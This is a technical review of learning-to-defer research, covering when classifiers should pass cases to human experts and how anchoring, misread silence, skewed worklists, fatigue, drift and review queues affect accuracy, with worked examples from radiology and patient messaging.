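The classifier was right on 60% of the delegated photographs and on 75.8% of the whole test set. Combining its answers on the photographs it kept with the participants' answers on the rest gives an accuracy of 80.0%, higher than either the classifier or the participants achieved alone. These figures imply that the system delegated about 17% of the photographs.

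The 17-point accuracy gap between people with delegated photographs and people working alone does not show that delegation made anyone more accurate, because the groups saw different photographs and the system had learned which ones suit people. If participants answered the same way in every group, they would be right on about 64% of the photographs the system kept for itself.

The two groups with delegated photographs drew from the same pool, so comparing them tests whether knowing about the delegation matters. Their accuracy differed by less than one point, but with about 65 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point loss to a 5-point gain.

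Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do a task. On a seven-point scale, people given delegated photographs averaged about 5.3 and people working alone averaged 4.6. But participants rated themselves after labelling, and people who have just labelled easier photographs have good reason to feel confident. The higher accuracy may therefore have raised the ratings, rather than the other way round.

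Deferred cases are more likely to be hard for people when the person and the classifier struggle with the same things. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this by asking people whether an animal was present in photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Without seeing the model's answer, participants were right on 66.3% of the images that the model classified correctly and on only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is about chance.

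### Showing the classifier's answer

A system can tell the person that it deferred, what it would have answered, both, or neither. Bondi and colleagues compared these four options with 198 people recruited online. Each person saw 80 different images that a deferral rule had passed to humans, 20 under each option, and the researchers varied which images went with which option. They chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half.

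| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two values follow from the published averages. Telling people about the deferral significantly raised their accuracy, and showing them the prediction significantly lowered it. The researchers suspect that people who knew about the deferral expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but did not record response times, which might have tested this. The 3.5-point gain is within the range that Hemmer and colleagues' experiment could not rule out, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

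The harm from the prediction comes from **anchoring**, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. People agreed with the model 8 percentage points more often when they saw only its prediction. The increase was 11.6 points when they were unsure and 4.5 when they were confident. Seeing the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images the model got wrong. Correct predictions have a smaller effect because people often already agree with them.

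Given these two numbers, if the model is right on a share *p* of the deferred images, showing its prediction changes human accuracy by 5.1*p* − 8.7(1 − *p*) points, which is positive only when *p* is above 63%. In the experiment *p* was 50%, by design. Among all 1,297 images that the rule deferred from the test set, the model was right on 57.7%, so showing the prediction would still have lowered accuracy, but by less than one point. A deferral rule sends people the cases on which its classifier is weak, so the classifier's predictions are least useful as advice on those cases.

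Bondi and colleagues expect that these effects will not carry over to every task or level of expertise. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti images took the same test. Both did better when they knew about the deferral, but the other effects differed somewhat.

### Reading meaning into silence

When a system hides its answer, people can't anchor on it, but they may draw conclusions from its absence. This is a particular risk when one patient needs several decisions and the system withholds only some of its predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied this risk with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

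The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. A model scored each cause separately. Every clinician worked through nine written cases based on real patients, the first three without AI and the other six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and chose 28 of the 135 made for 45 patients. The model was right on about a tenth of those 28.

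The table covers only those 28 predictions. An unneeded treatment is one given to a patient without the condition, and a missed treatment is one withheld from a patient who has it.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Misleading predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
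| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the bad predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than when they worked without AI. Of every hundred patients who had one of these conditions, 11 more went untreated. That increase was statistically significant, but the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

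The evidence on missed diagnoses is weaker. They rose by 7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. Diagnostic accuracy, the study's prespecified main outcome, was almost back at its starting level.

One explanation is that when the model gave no prediction for a condition, clinicians assumed the patient did not have it. Before continuing, they had to tick a statement that the tool might or might not believe that the patient had the condition, but Jabbour and colleagues cannot be certain that everyone understood it. The diagnoses fit this explanation, because clinicians diagnosed these conditions less often whether or not the patient had them, and false alarms fell from 28% to 21%. The treatments fit it less well, because unneeded treatments did not fall below the level without AI. Another possibility is that the conditions with a visible score came to mind more easily,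 so clinicians gave the others less thought. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, missed treatments rose by 13 points, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. This could be because people learn what a deferral means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

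The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with them. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the result, though, because missed treatments fell slightly on the other 107 predictions, which both groups saw.

The recorded-answer method would have put clinicians' accuracy on the withheld predictions at 62%, but it was 55%. Deferral was still far better than letting the model decide, since the model was right on only 10% of them.

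### A deferred set full of one class

Deferral can also skew a person's worklist toward one kind of case. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested a confidence threshold, confidence comparison and the realizable-consistent surrogate of Mozannar and colleagues on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. With a target of deferring 10% of all images, the three methods deferred 48%, 46% and 38% of the images with a collapsed lung.

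A classifier that has seen few examples of a class tends to be unsure about it, and all these rules defer more readily when the classifier is unsure. Deferring these cases can be right, since a radiologist may recognise a collapsed lung that the classifier would miss, but it makes rare conditions more common among the deferred images. If a hospital has 1,000 images and 32 show a collapsed lung, these rates would put 12 to 15 collapsed lungs among the 100 deferred images, compared with about three in a random hundred.

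The researchers then made one class rare in three other tasks by cutting its training examples, again with coverage at 90%. The table shows that class's share of the deferred set before and after the cut.

| Task | Confidence threshold | Confidence comparison | Realizable-consistent surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy pictures | 53% → 91% | 46% → 67% | 51% → 90% |
| Hate speech | 47% → 92% | 50% → 90% | 47% → 93% |
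| CIFAR-10H | 7% → 27% | 7% → 33% | 6% → 30% |

In the galaxy and hate speech tasks, a class that is rare in training but common in use can make up nearly all of the deferred set. The effect is milder for collapsed lungs. They are also rare in the hospital, so over-deferral makes the radiologist's worklist more balanced than the full stream of images.

Pesenti and colleagues tested how people respond to a lopsided set in an experiment with 226 participants, who sorted galaxies into smooth ones and ones with visible structure, such as spiral arms. Each participant classified 150 pictures that the realizable-consistent method had deferred. Participants knew that a model had passed these pictures on, but they didn't know what mixture to expect and got no feedback. The researchers randomly assigned them to a set with 75 pictures of each class, a set with 135 smooth galaxies and 15 others, or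 the reverse. All three sets drew on the same two pools of pictures, so their difficulty was the same on average.

| Deferred set | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 0.62 | about 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Balanced | 0.72 | about 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 10% smooth | 0.79 | about 0.65 | 0.66 |

The values for non-smooth galaxies are calculated from the other accuracies and the published odds ratios. People were less accurate on the class that made up most of their set. For smooth galaxies, the drop from 0.72 in the balanced group to 0.62 was statistically significant, but the rise to 0.79 was not. For non-smooth galaxies, both differences from the balanced group were significant.

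The overall effect of the mixture was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.735), which seems to conflict with the last column. That analysis gives the two classes equal weight, and by that measure the three groups scored about 0.75, 0.75 and 0.72, because gains on the rare class offset losses on the common one. But nine in ten pictures in a 90/10 set belong to the common class, so people given that set were 9 or 10 points less accurate on the whole set. The effect was significant in a second analysis that did not separate the classes (p = 0.007), which is more relevant to a manager who counts errors on the pictures as they arrive.

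People were most accurate on the rare class here, the opposite of what research on visual search would suggest. Airport screeners and people reading mammograms tend to miss a target when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues instead propose a **test-taker's effect**, named after students who doubt a correct answer because they have already chosen the same option several times in a row. They suggest that people expected a fairly even mix of classes and adjusted their answers towards it.

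The totals support the idea that people leaned towards an even split. Participants with the mostly smooth set called about 57% of their pictures smooth, but would have called about 67% smooth if they had judged each galaxy as the balanced group did. Participants with the mostly non-smooth set called about 39% smooth, compared with about 27% if they had judged as the balanced group did.

The researchers devised their direct test of the explanation after seeing the main result, so it was exploratory. They looked at the trials on which a participant changed answer and asked whether the change was more often wrong after a long run of identical answers. In the two lopsided groups, the odds of a correct change fell with each further identical answer, by about 8% with the mostly smooth set and 5% with the mostly non-smooth set. The balanced group showed no such decline.

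Part of this pattern would appear even if runs had no effect on participants. Few galaxies in the mostly smooth set were non-smooth, so an answer of "non-smooth" was right only about one time in five, while an answer of "smooth" was nearly always right. Long runs were more often runs of "smooth" answers, so the answers that ended them were more often "non-smooth" and therefore more often wrong. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants and between pictures, but not for the direction of the change. The effect of the mixture on accuracy is well supported because the researchers randomised the mixture. The reason for the effect is uncertain, and they do not regard their own explanation as conclusive.

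Tiredness probably isn't the cause, because accuracy stayed level over the three blocks of 50 pictures. It is less clear whether professionals would behave the same way. These participants had about ten minutes and no feedback, whereas a radiologist who reads deferred images for months, and sometimes learns the true findings, would get used to the mixture.

### What happens to the deferral rule

A rule tuned to recorded answers compares the classifier's accuracy with *a*₀(*x*), but the errors made when the rule is in use depend on *a*_r(*x*). The rule therefore chooses wrongly when the classifier's accuracy lies between *a*₀(*x*) and *a*_r(*x*).

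Suppose a classifier is right on 68% of X-rays with a faint spot, and that radiologists respond to the mix of cases as the participants did with galaxies. In past records, the radiologist is right on 72% of these images, so the rule defers all of them. They soon make up nine tenths of the worklist, and the radiologist's accuracy on them falls to 62%. Deferral then adds six errors per hundred of these images instead of preventing four.

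A rule can also defer too little. In the Serengeti experiment, people were right on 58.4% of images with no message and 61.9% when they knew that the AI had deferred. If a classifier were right on 60% of such images, a rule that used the 58.4% figure would leave them to the classifier, although people who knew about the deferral would do slightly better.

Neither mistake appears in an evaluation that looks up recorded answers, because it gives the person the same accuracy under every rule. In the X-ray example, it would report 28 errors per hundred deferred images when the true number is 38. It would also rank two deferral methods wrongly if one produced a more lopsided worklist.

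Retraining on the radiologist's new answers corrects the estimate of their accuracy, but the deferral rule may keep changing. The radiologist is now 62% accurate on images with a faint spot, so the retrained rule stops deferring them. A few still reach the radiologist, perhaps because a nurse sends them by hand. These are now a small part of the worklist, and the radiologist's accuracy on them rises to 79%. After the next round of retraining, the rule defers every image with a faint spot again.

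The derivation of the optimal rule chose between classifier and expert separately at each *x*, which works only if the decision on one kind of image has no effect on how well the expert reads the others. When experts' accuracy depends on the mixture of images deferred to them, the developer has to compare whole policies instead. The best policy may defer some of the images with a faint spot and keep the rest, even though the model cannot tell them apart. The standard rule could do that only at an exact tie.

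The clinicians' fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% would not change the decision to defer on predictions where the model is right 10% of the time, but it would if the model were right 58% of the time. The kind of error also matters, because a rule that gives extra weight to missed treatments would underestimate the harm of deferring if it used the recorded rate of these errors, 31%, instead of 42%.

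### Measuring accuracy under the system

The direct remedy is to collect expert answers under the conditions in which the system will run, with its messages and its mixture of cases. The user studies suggest what to compare:

- To detect a change in behaviour, have radiologists read the same images inside and outside the system. Average accuracy before and after the launch also reflects the choice of cases.
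- To detect anchoring, hide the classifier's answer for a random half of the deferred images, or record the radiologist's answer before showing it.
- To detect misread silence, look at missed and unneeded treatments separately. Overall accuracy can hide a shift from one to the other.
- To detect an effect of the mixture, vary the share of each finding at random between readers or weeks.

Some remedies take little effort. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be lopsided, although they did not test this. Images that a hospital sends to radiologists at random for evaluation would also make the worklist more like the full stream of images. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training to teach clinicians that they still have to consider a condition when the model gives no prediction for it.

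Testing every possible policy on people would be too expensive, so it matters whether behaviour under a few arrangements predicts behaviour under others. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers some evidence that it does. The paper studies online fact-checking and develops a method for predicting how well people and an AI will do together without a detailed theory of how people decide. The method allows for people putting in less effort when AI is involved, as participants did when the AI's prediction was confident. For the second round of the experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, planned to have 2,000 people each judge eight claims under every form of AI assistance. They report that the method accurately predicted the performance of policies not used to fit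 it.

The best policy in their experiment automated the claims the AI was confident about and passed the uncertain ones to people with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. In the Serengeti study, showing predictions on deferred images lowered accuracy. A developer cannot assume that showing the prediction will help or harm, but can measure the effect with a small randomised test before choosing the threshold.

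## Can the deferral rule follow an expert whose accuracy or availability changes?

A rule trained on a radiologist's average accuracy treats the first image of a shift like the last, even if the radiologist tires in between. Recent methods let the expert's accuracy depend on a state *s* as well as on the image, and defer exactly when

$$\max_y \eta_y(x)\;\le\;a(x,s).$$

The state can be the time of day, the number of cases the radiologist has read, or whether the radiologist's latest answers were right. A change in the expert's accuracy, like an error in estimating it, alters the right decision only if it moves the expert's accuracy from above the classifier's to below it, or the reverse.

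### Following the expert's recent answers

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, assume that the task stays the same while the expert's accuracy changes over a session. Their system passes each image through a recurrent network that carries memory from one case to the next. The network also receives one bit recording whether the expert's last observed answer was right. This bit is available for every case in training, but in use the system receives the expert's answers only on the cases it defers, so it repeats the last observed value until the next deferral. The training loss is the cross-entropy surrogate, summed over the session. At its minimum, the deferral share is *a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is now the expert's accuracy given the history, so the consistency proof still works if the network is flexible enough. A simpler version has no memory and learns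 a separate deferral score for each position in the session.

The researchers tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts. The experts' accuracy over 50 steps followed that of three real crowd workers in their CIFAR-10H sessions. The table shows system accuracy.

| Method | Worker with a sharp late fall | Worker with a temporary lapse | Worker with a mild late decline |
|---|---|---|---|
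| One rule for the whole session | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate score for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network with feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Nearly all the gain came from learning the drift schedule in advance, and feedback on the expert's answers added at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the learned pattern. It added 0.58 points for the first worker when the researchers temporarily lowered that worker's accuracy by a further 15 points.

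The system also beat the single rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points when the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, although the smallest gain was within the noise. This test shows that the gains survive when a worker's errors depend on the picture. It doesn't show that a worker would drift in the same way in another session, because the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers per worker. The three workers were also unusual, since the researchers chose them from the 18 of 2,571 CIFAR-10H workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session.

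For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues based the pattern of drift on a 2021 study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, which compared each preliminary report with the version a senior doctor had reviewed. They scaled this pattern to the accuracies of real radiologists, which ran from about 70% to 89%. Within that range the drift was too small to change which cases to defer, so they amplified it until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, which they call a stress test. With this amplified drift, the average AUROC (the chance that an image with a finding gets a higher score than one without it) rose from 0.792 for a single rule per weekday to about 0.837. Their need to amplify the drift suggests that realistic fatigue may often not change whether a radiologist is more accurate than the classifier.

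### When deferral itself causes the fatigue

In these experiments, the expert tires at the same rate however many cases the system sends. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead make accuracy depend on the number ρ of cases the expert has already read in the session. Their curve rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped path. For one of their examples, in a session of 100 cases, accuracy climbs from 0.90 to 1 over the first five readings and then follows

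$$w(\rho)=0.7+\frac{0.3}{1+\exp\big(0.1\,(\rho-37.5)\big)}$$

Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of a hundred X-rays that look equally hard.

| Cases the radiologist has read | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's accuracy on the next case | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Best choice | defer | defer | defer | keep | keep |

A radiologist who reads all 100 images is right 90% of the time on the first but only 70% on the last, while the classifier is right 80% of the time throughout. The radiologist's accuracy falls below the classifier's after 45 readings, so the system should defer the first 45 images and keep the rest. This gives about 15 errors, compared with 19 if the radiologist reads every image and 20 if the classifier does. A rule that used only the radiologist's average accuracy over the session, 81%, would defer every image.

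Comparing the classifier's and the expert's accuracy case by case is not enough when each reading tires the expert for later ones. Suppose the session starts with 40 routine images, on which the classifier is right 88% of the time, followed by 40 hard ones, on which it is right 60% of the time. The case-by-case rule sends the radiologist 34 of the routine images for small gains in accuracy, then sends all the hard ones when the radiologist is already tired, and the system makes about 12 errors. If the classifier handles all the routine images and the radiologist reads only the hard ones, the system makes between 7 and 8 errors.

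Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the session as a planning problem. The state consists of the current image and the count ρ, which goes up by one with each deferral, and the reward is 1 for each right answer. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest total reward. The developer also sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of deferred cases. Training penalises a policy that breaks either limit and raises the penalty until the policy complies. Setting the limits at 55% and 65%, for example, gives a coverage of about 40%. The count requires no true labels, so the system can follow an expert without feedback, but it can't detect changes that the count doesn't capture, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep on a particular radiologist.

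The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over all coverage levels and multiplied by 100. For the older methods, which all assume a fixed expert, it shows the best of four.

| Simulated expert | Best older method, trained on this curve | Fatigue-aware, trained on this curve | Best older method, new curve | Fatigue-aware, new curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8 | 79.6 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
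| Normal fatigue | 73.1 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 76.2 |
| Rapid fatigue | 67.4 | 72.4 | 67.5 | 71.7 |

The fatigue-aware method has a larger advantage with an expert who tires than with one who stays accurate. On a fatigue curve from training, the advantage is largest under rapid fatigue (5.0 points). On a new curve, it is slightly smaller under rapid fatigue (4.2 points) than under normal fatigue (4.6). To test whether planning mattered, the researchers gave an older method a memory and a workload count but kept its ordinary training loss. It improved when the system deferred few cases and got worse when the system deferred many, which is when fatigue builds up most.

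No people took part in these experiments. In a section on human studies, Zhang and colleagues use a published curve from mammogram reading, in which recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but they apply it to simulated experts who label colon tissue. Their model also has no recovery during a session, so a radiologist who stopped after 45 images would be just as tired at the end of the day. The model treats every case as equally tiring, although deferred cases are probably more tiring than average.

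### Learning which expert to ask

A hospital may have no past sessions to train on, or its staff may change in ways that past sessions don't show. The system then has to learn while it is in use, which is called **online learning**. It learns how good an expert is only by asking that expert, so if it underrates an expert and stops asking, it can't correct the mistake. Suppose a new radiologist is right on 85% of a kind of image and the classifier on 75%. There is an 18% chance that the radiologist gets seven or fewer of the first ten images right. A system that relies on this record would then use the classifier for all later images of this kind, making ten extra errors per hundred indefinitely. If the system overrates a radiologist, it keeps asking, and the new answers correct the estimate. A system that tracks drift can also keep underrating an expert. Mou and colleagues note that if it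 has stopped deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when the expert recovers.

The usual solution is **exploration**, sometimes choosing an option that currently looks worse in order to learn about it. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a pool of experts who come and go. For each case, the system scores every label and every expert on duty. It normally takes the highest score, but with probability γ it picks an option at random. The only feedback is whether the chosen option was right. Training weights each observation by the inverse of the probability of choosing that option, as with the loan records. In the basic version, γ starts at one half and then falls as *t*^(−1/3), reaching 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth.

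When the rule explores, it chooses at random among the labels as well as the experts. With three possible findings and two radiologists on duty, three in five exploratory choices would give a patient a randomly chosen finding. At the thousandth case, a patient would have about a 4% chance of getting a wrong finding because of exploration. A hospital would have to limit exploration to asking radiologists, which the guarantee as stated does not cover.

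The guarantee concerns **regret**, the system's total expected loss minus that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of cases *T*, the average excess loss per case shrinks towards zero. Dang and colleagues prove a bound that grows as *T*^(2/3), under assumptions that include linear scores. At that rate, cutting the bound on average excess loss to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases. They also prove a tighter bound, proportional to √*T*, under a condition they describe as a theoretical low-noise regime. One option must account for nearly all of a total that adds the label probabilities to one minus the expected cost of each expert on duty. The label probabilities alone add up to one, so no expert can account for more than half. The condition can therefore hold only where deferral is unnecessary, because one label is almost certain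 and every available expert is nearly useless.

A system can also have low regret and still make many errors when experts drift. Suppose doctor A is right on 90% of the first 500 cases and 50% of the next 500, while doctor B is right on 50% and then 90%. Always asking the same doctor gives 300 errors, and a fixed rule with no information about time can't do better. A system that also makes 300 errors has no regret relative to that rule, but switching doctors halfway would give only 100. A fixed rule can make that switch only if its inputs include a sign of the change, such as the date.

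In the main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four topics. Three simulated experts each knew two topics, and their knowledge and availability changed during the experiment. The system mostly asked experts about topics they currently knew, and its accuracy rose over time. The experiment used a higher exploration rate than the theory, which works out to about 6,100 random choices.

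### Waiting for the expert

Dang and colleagues assume that the system finds out at once whether its own answer was right. In many workplaces, it would find out only if a person reviewed the case, and reviews take time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a language model whose uncertain answers join a queue for human experts. The system learns whether the model was right only on deferred questions, and only after a review. The experts in this setup are always right, so the system has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence.

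If the system overrates the model at some confidence level, it accepts those answers and never receives the labels that would correct the estimate, which is the reverse of the danger with the new radiologist. The algorithm therefore uses a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy still compatible with the reviews so far. In a run of 100,000 questions, if the model is right in all 20 reviews, the estimate is only 0.50, but if it is right in all 200, the estimate is 0.93. While the estimate is low, the system tends to defer, which collects the missing labels.

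Each deferral also delays the cases behind it. The system defers if its estimate of the model's accuracy is below a threshold

$$\tau_t(b)=1-\frac{M_t(b)}{c_e}$$

where *b* is the number of cases waiting, *c*_e is the cost of a wrong answer, and *M*_t(*b*) is the cost of the review plus the expected extra waiting that it causes. The paper's experiments set the cost of a wrong answer at 1, a review at 0.25 and each round of waiting at 0.03, and the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds. With these numbers, the threshold in the last round is 0.69 if the queue is empty, 0.52 if two cases are waiting and 0.35 if four are. The system should therefore defer a question on which the model is right 60% of the time if the experts are free, and accept the model's answer if two cases are already waiting. A fixed workload limit would treat the two situations alike as long as the experts were under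 their limit.

The regret of this algorithm grows at most as √(*KT*), up to logarithmic factors, for *K* confidence levels, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Regret is measured against the best policy that faces the same queue and already knows the model's accuracy. According to the paper, Lykouris and Weng (2025) studied a related problem, in which the system learns a classifier online and also decides which cases get human review and in what order. Their benchmark allocates reviews by average arrival and service rates and assumes that accepted cases are reviewed immediately.

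The experiments used recorded answers from real language models to mathematics and medical exam questions, but simulated the queue. A version that used the plain average of past reviews instead of the pessimistic estimate fell into the trap. Algorithms that ignored the queue did much worse when reviews were slow. Because the method assumes that experts are always right, it does not account for a reviewer who tires as the queue grows, which is when the system relies on that reviewer most.

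### Correcting an answer instead of adopting it

All these methods either use the expert's answer unchanged or don't ask for it. A system could also ask and then correct the answer. Suppose a radiologist's tumour measurements are on average 3 mm too large, with a random error whose variance is 1 mm². The mean squared error of the raw measurements is 10 mm², compared with 4 mm² for the model, so an ordinary deferral rule never asks the radiologist. Subtracting 3 mm from each measurement lowers the radiologist's error to 1 mm², which makes asking worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 3 mm².

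Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, develop this idea for predictions of numbers. If the model predicts *h* and the expert answers *M*, the final prediction is

$$\hat Y=M+\Delta(M-h)$$

The system chooses both the expert and the correction function Δ before it sees the answer. Because Δ depends on the disagreement *M* − *h*, it can do more than remove a constant bias. For example, Δ(*d*) = −*d*/2 gives the average of the two predictions. The experiments use a cubic polynomial for Δ and learn one version for each expert and another shared by all experts. The shared version allows some correction of a new expert's answers from the start.

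Learning the correction and learning whom to ask interfere with each other. When the system first asks the radiologist above, it hasn't yet learned to subtract 3 mm, so the squared error is about 10 and the system may stop asking. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the total extra error from unfinished corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of answers requested. Their router allows for this error and gives a bonus to experts whose performance is still uncertain. Its regret grows as √*T* log(*T* + 1), measured against a rule that uses the best expert and correction for every case.

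The proof assumes that the true outcome is known after every round and that the best correction for each expert depends on the recorded context in a fixed way. The second assumption fails if an expert's bias changes for unrecorded reasons.

The researchers compared their method with seven others that used the experts' answers unchanged, on one synthetic stream and three streams of temperature data. Its total cost, including fees, was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best alternative on each stream. Most of this gain probably comes from the correction, because a simpler router that used the same correction did equally well on three of the four streams. The experts on the temperature streams were simulated sensors and fixed prediction models, whose biases don't react to correction. A radiologist who learned that the system subtracts 3 mm might start measuring more carefully, and the system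 would then report tumours as smaller than they are. Correction also means that the doctor no longer decides the final number.

### Testing these methods on people

All the experts in these experiments are simulated, except the three crowd workers whose answers Mou and colleagues replayed. In simulation, the algorithms can follow drift of the assumed form. It is unknown whether radiologists' accuracy drifts enough, and regularly enough, for this to matter. Ordinary hospital records can't easily answer the question, because accuracy also depends on the cases. If an emergency department sees its most complicated patients at night, for example, accuracy will fall then even if nobody is tired.

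A useful study would follow the same readers through many working sessions, with an independent true label for every case and cases in random order, so that late images are no harder than early ones. If accuracy fell from 90% over the first twenty cases to 80% over the last twenty, measuring that fall to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take about 400 readings from each end of the session, or 20 sessions. Pooled across readers, those sessions would show only the average fall. To learn whether each reader has a stable pattern of drift, researchers would need about 20 sessions per reader and would have to check that a curve fitted to the earlier sessions predicts the later ones.

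The study should also randomly vary how many cases the system defers in each session. Otherwise, it can't distinguish fatigue caused by the deferred cases from fatigue caused by the time of day. A system that treats both kinds of fatigue the same way will keep sending cases to a reader even when those cases are causing the fatigue.

Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of an expert's correctness over time to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using such records only for the deferral decision. They add that experts should be able to override the system when it takes over more cases because it rates them as less reliable.

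## When should a language model pass a free-form answer to a human?

Suppose a hospital lets a language model answer patients' written questions, and a nurse can take over any of them. One patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. As with X-rays, the system should pass the question on if the nurse is more likely to answer it correctly, by a large enough margin to justify the cost of the nurse's time. But almost every method so far assumes the answer is one of a few labels, whereas a reply to a patient is free-form text.

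### What changes when the answer is text

The surrogate losses give one score to each possible label and one to deferral. Free-form replies to a patient are too numerous to score this way, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Extractive question answering has far fewer possible answers, because each must be a stretch of words copied from a given text. A 300-word text has 45,150 of them. *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) scores the first and last words separately, which leaves 300 options for each, and extends the consistency results to this setting. Its experts are other models. The loss for consulting an expert is β, plus α if the expert's answer is wrong, so setting α to 0 treats the expert as always right. Several of the studies below make that assumption about people.

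A second difficulty is that a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.30 to "Yes, that's fine", and 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 to three ways of saying "Ask your doctor first". The most probable string is the yes, but the most probable meaning is the advice to ask, at 0.60. A rule based on single strings would pick the wrong answer and underestimate the model's confidence.

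The third difficulty is grading. A computer can check whether an expert's label *m* equals the truth *y*, but somebody has to read and judge the text replies of both the model and the nurse, and a reply may be only partly right. The decision rule can handle partial credit by comparing expected grades instead of probabilities of being right, but the grader's mistakes then affect its decisions. A common automatic grade, ROUGE-1, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. If the reference is "The drug is not safe for children", the answer "The drug is safe for children" scores 0.92 out of 1.

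A grader who judges the model's replies and the human's by different standards can reverse the decision about whether to pass a question on. Suppose the model answers 55% of some kind of question correctly and a nurse answers 70% correctly, and the system counts each request to the nurse as equivalent to 0.05 errors. If the grader marks 15% of the nurse's correct replies as wrong because they are terse, the nurse's measured accuracy falls to 59.5%. Subtracting 5 percentage points for the request leaves 54.5%, just below the model's 55%, so the system keeps questions that it should pass on. Graders should therefore not know who wrote each reply.

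### From sampled answers to a decision

A developer can leave the language model as it is and add a deferral rule, as in two-stage training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Have the model answer the question several times, with some randomness, and group the answers by meaning.
2. Turn the result into a confidence signal, such as the share of answers in the largest group.
3. Convert the signal into a probability, using past questions whose answers people have graded.
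4. Estimate the nurse's accuracy on the same kind of question, subtract the cost of asking, and defer if the result is higher than the model's probability.

Suppose six of ten sampled replies tell the patient to ask her doctor first. On past questions with this level of agreement, the model's most common answer was right 55% of the time and the nurse was right 70% of the time. The system subtracts 0.05 from the nurse's accuracy to account for the nurse's time, which leaves 0.65. This is higher than the model's 0.55, so the system passes the question to the nurse. Over 1,000 such questions, the model would make 450 errors, while the nurse would make 300, plus the equivalent of 50 more for the nurse's time.

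The same comparison can favor the model at both high and low agreement:

| Replies that agree | Model's accuracy | Nurse's accuracy | Nurse's accuracy less cost | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | model |
| 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | model |
| 6 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 | nurse |
| 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.37 | model |

In the last row, the replies may disagree because the patient didn't say which tablets she takes. The nurse can't know that either, so a better system would ask the patient.

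As with radiologists, estimating the accuracies in each row to within 5 points takes hundreds of graded answers. If the model is right 55% of the time, the developer has to grade about 380 answers from the model and a similar number from the nurse. The developer also has to repeat the grading when the model changes.

### Which signal to use

The signal that takes the least compute is the probability that the model assigned to its own words. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) gives longer answers lower scores. If each token has probability 0.95, five tokens give 0.77 and twenty give 0.36. The score also depends on wording, so it can be low for a correct answer that could be phrased in several ways.

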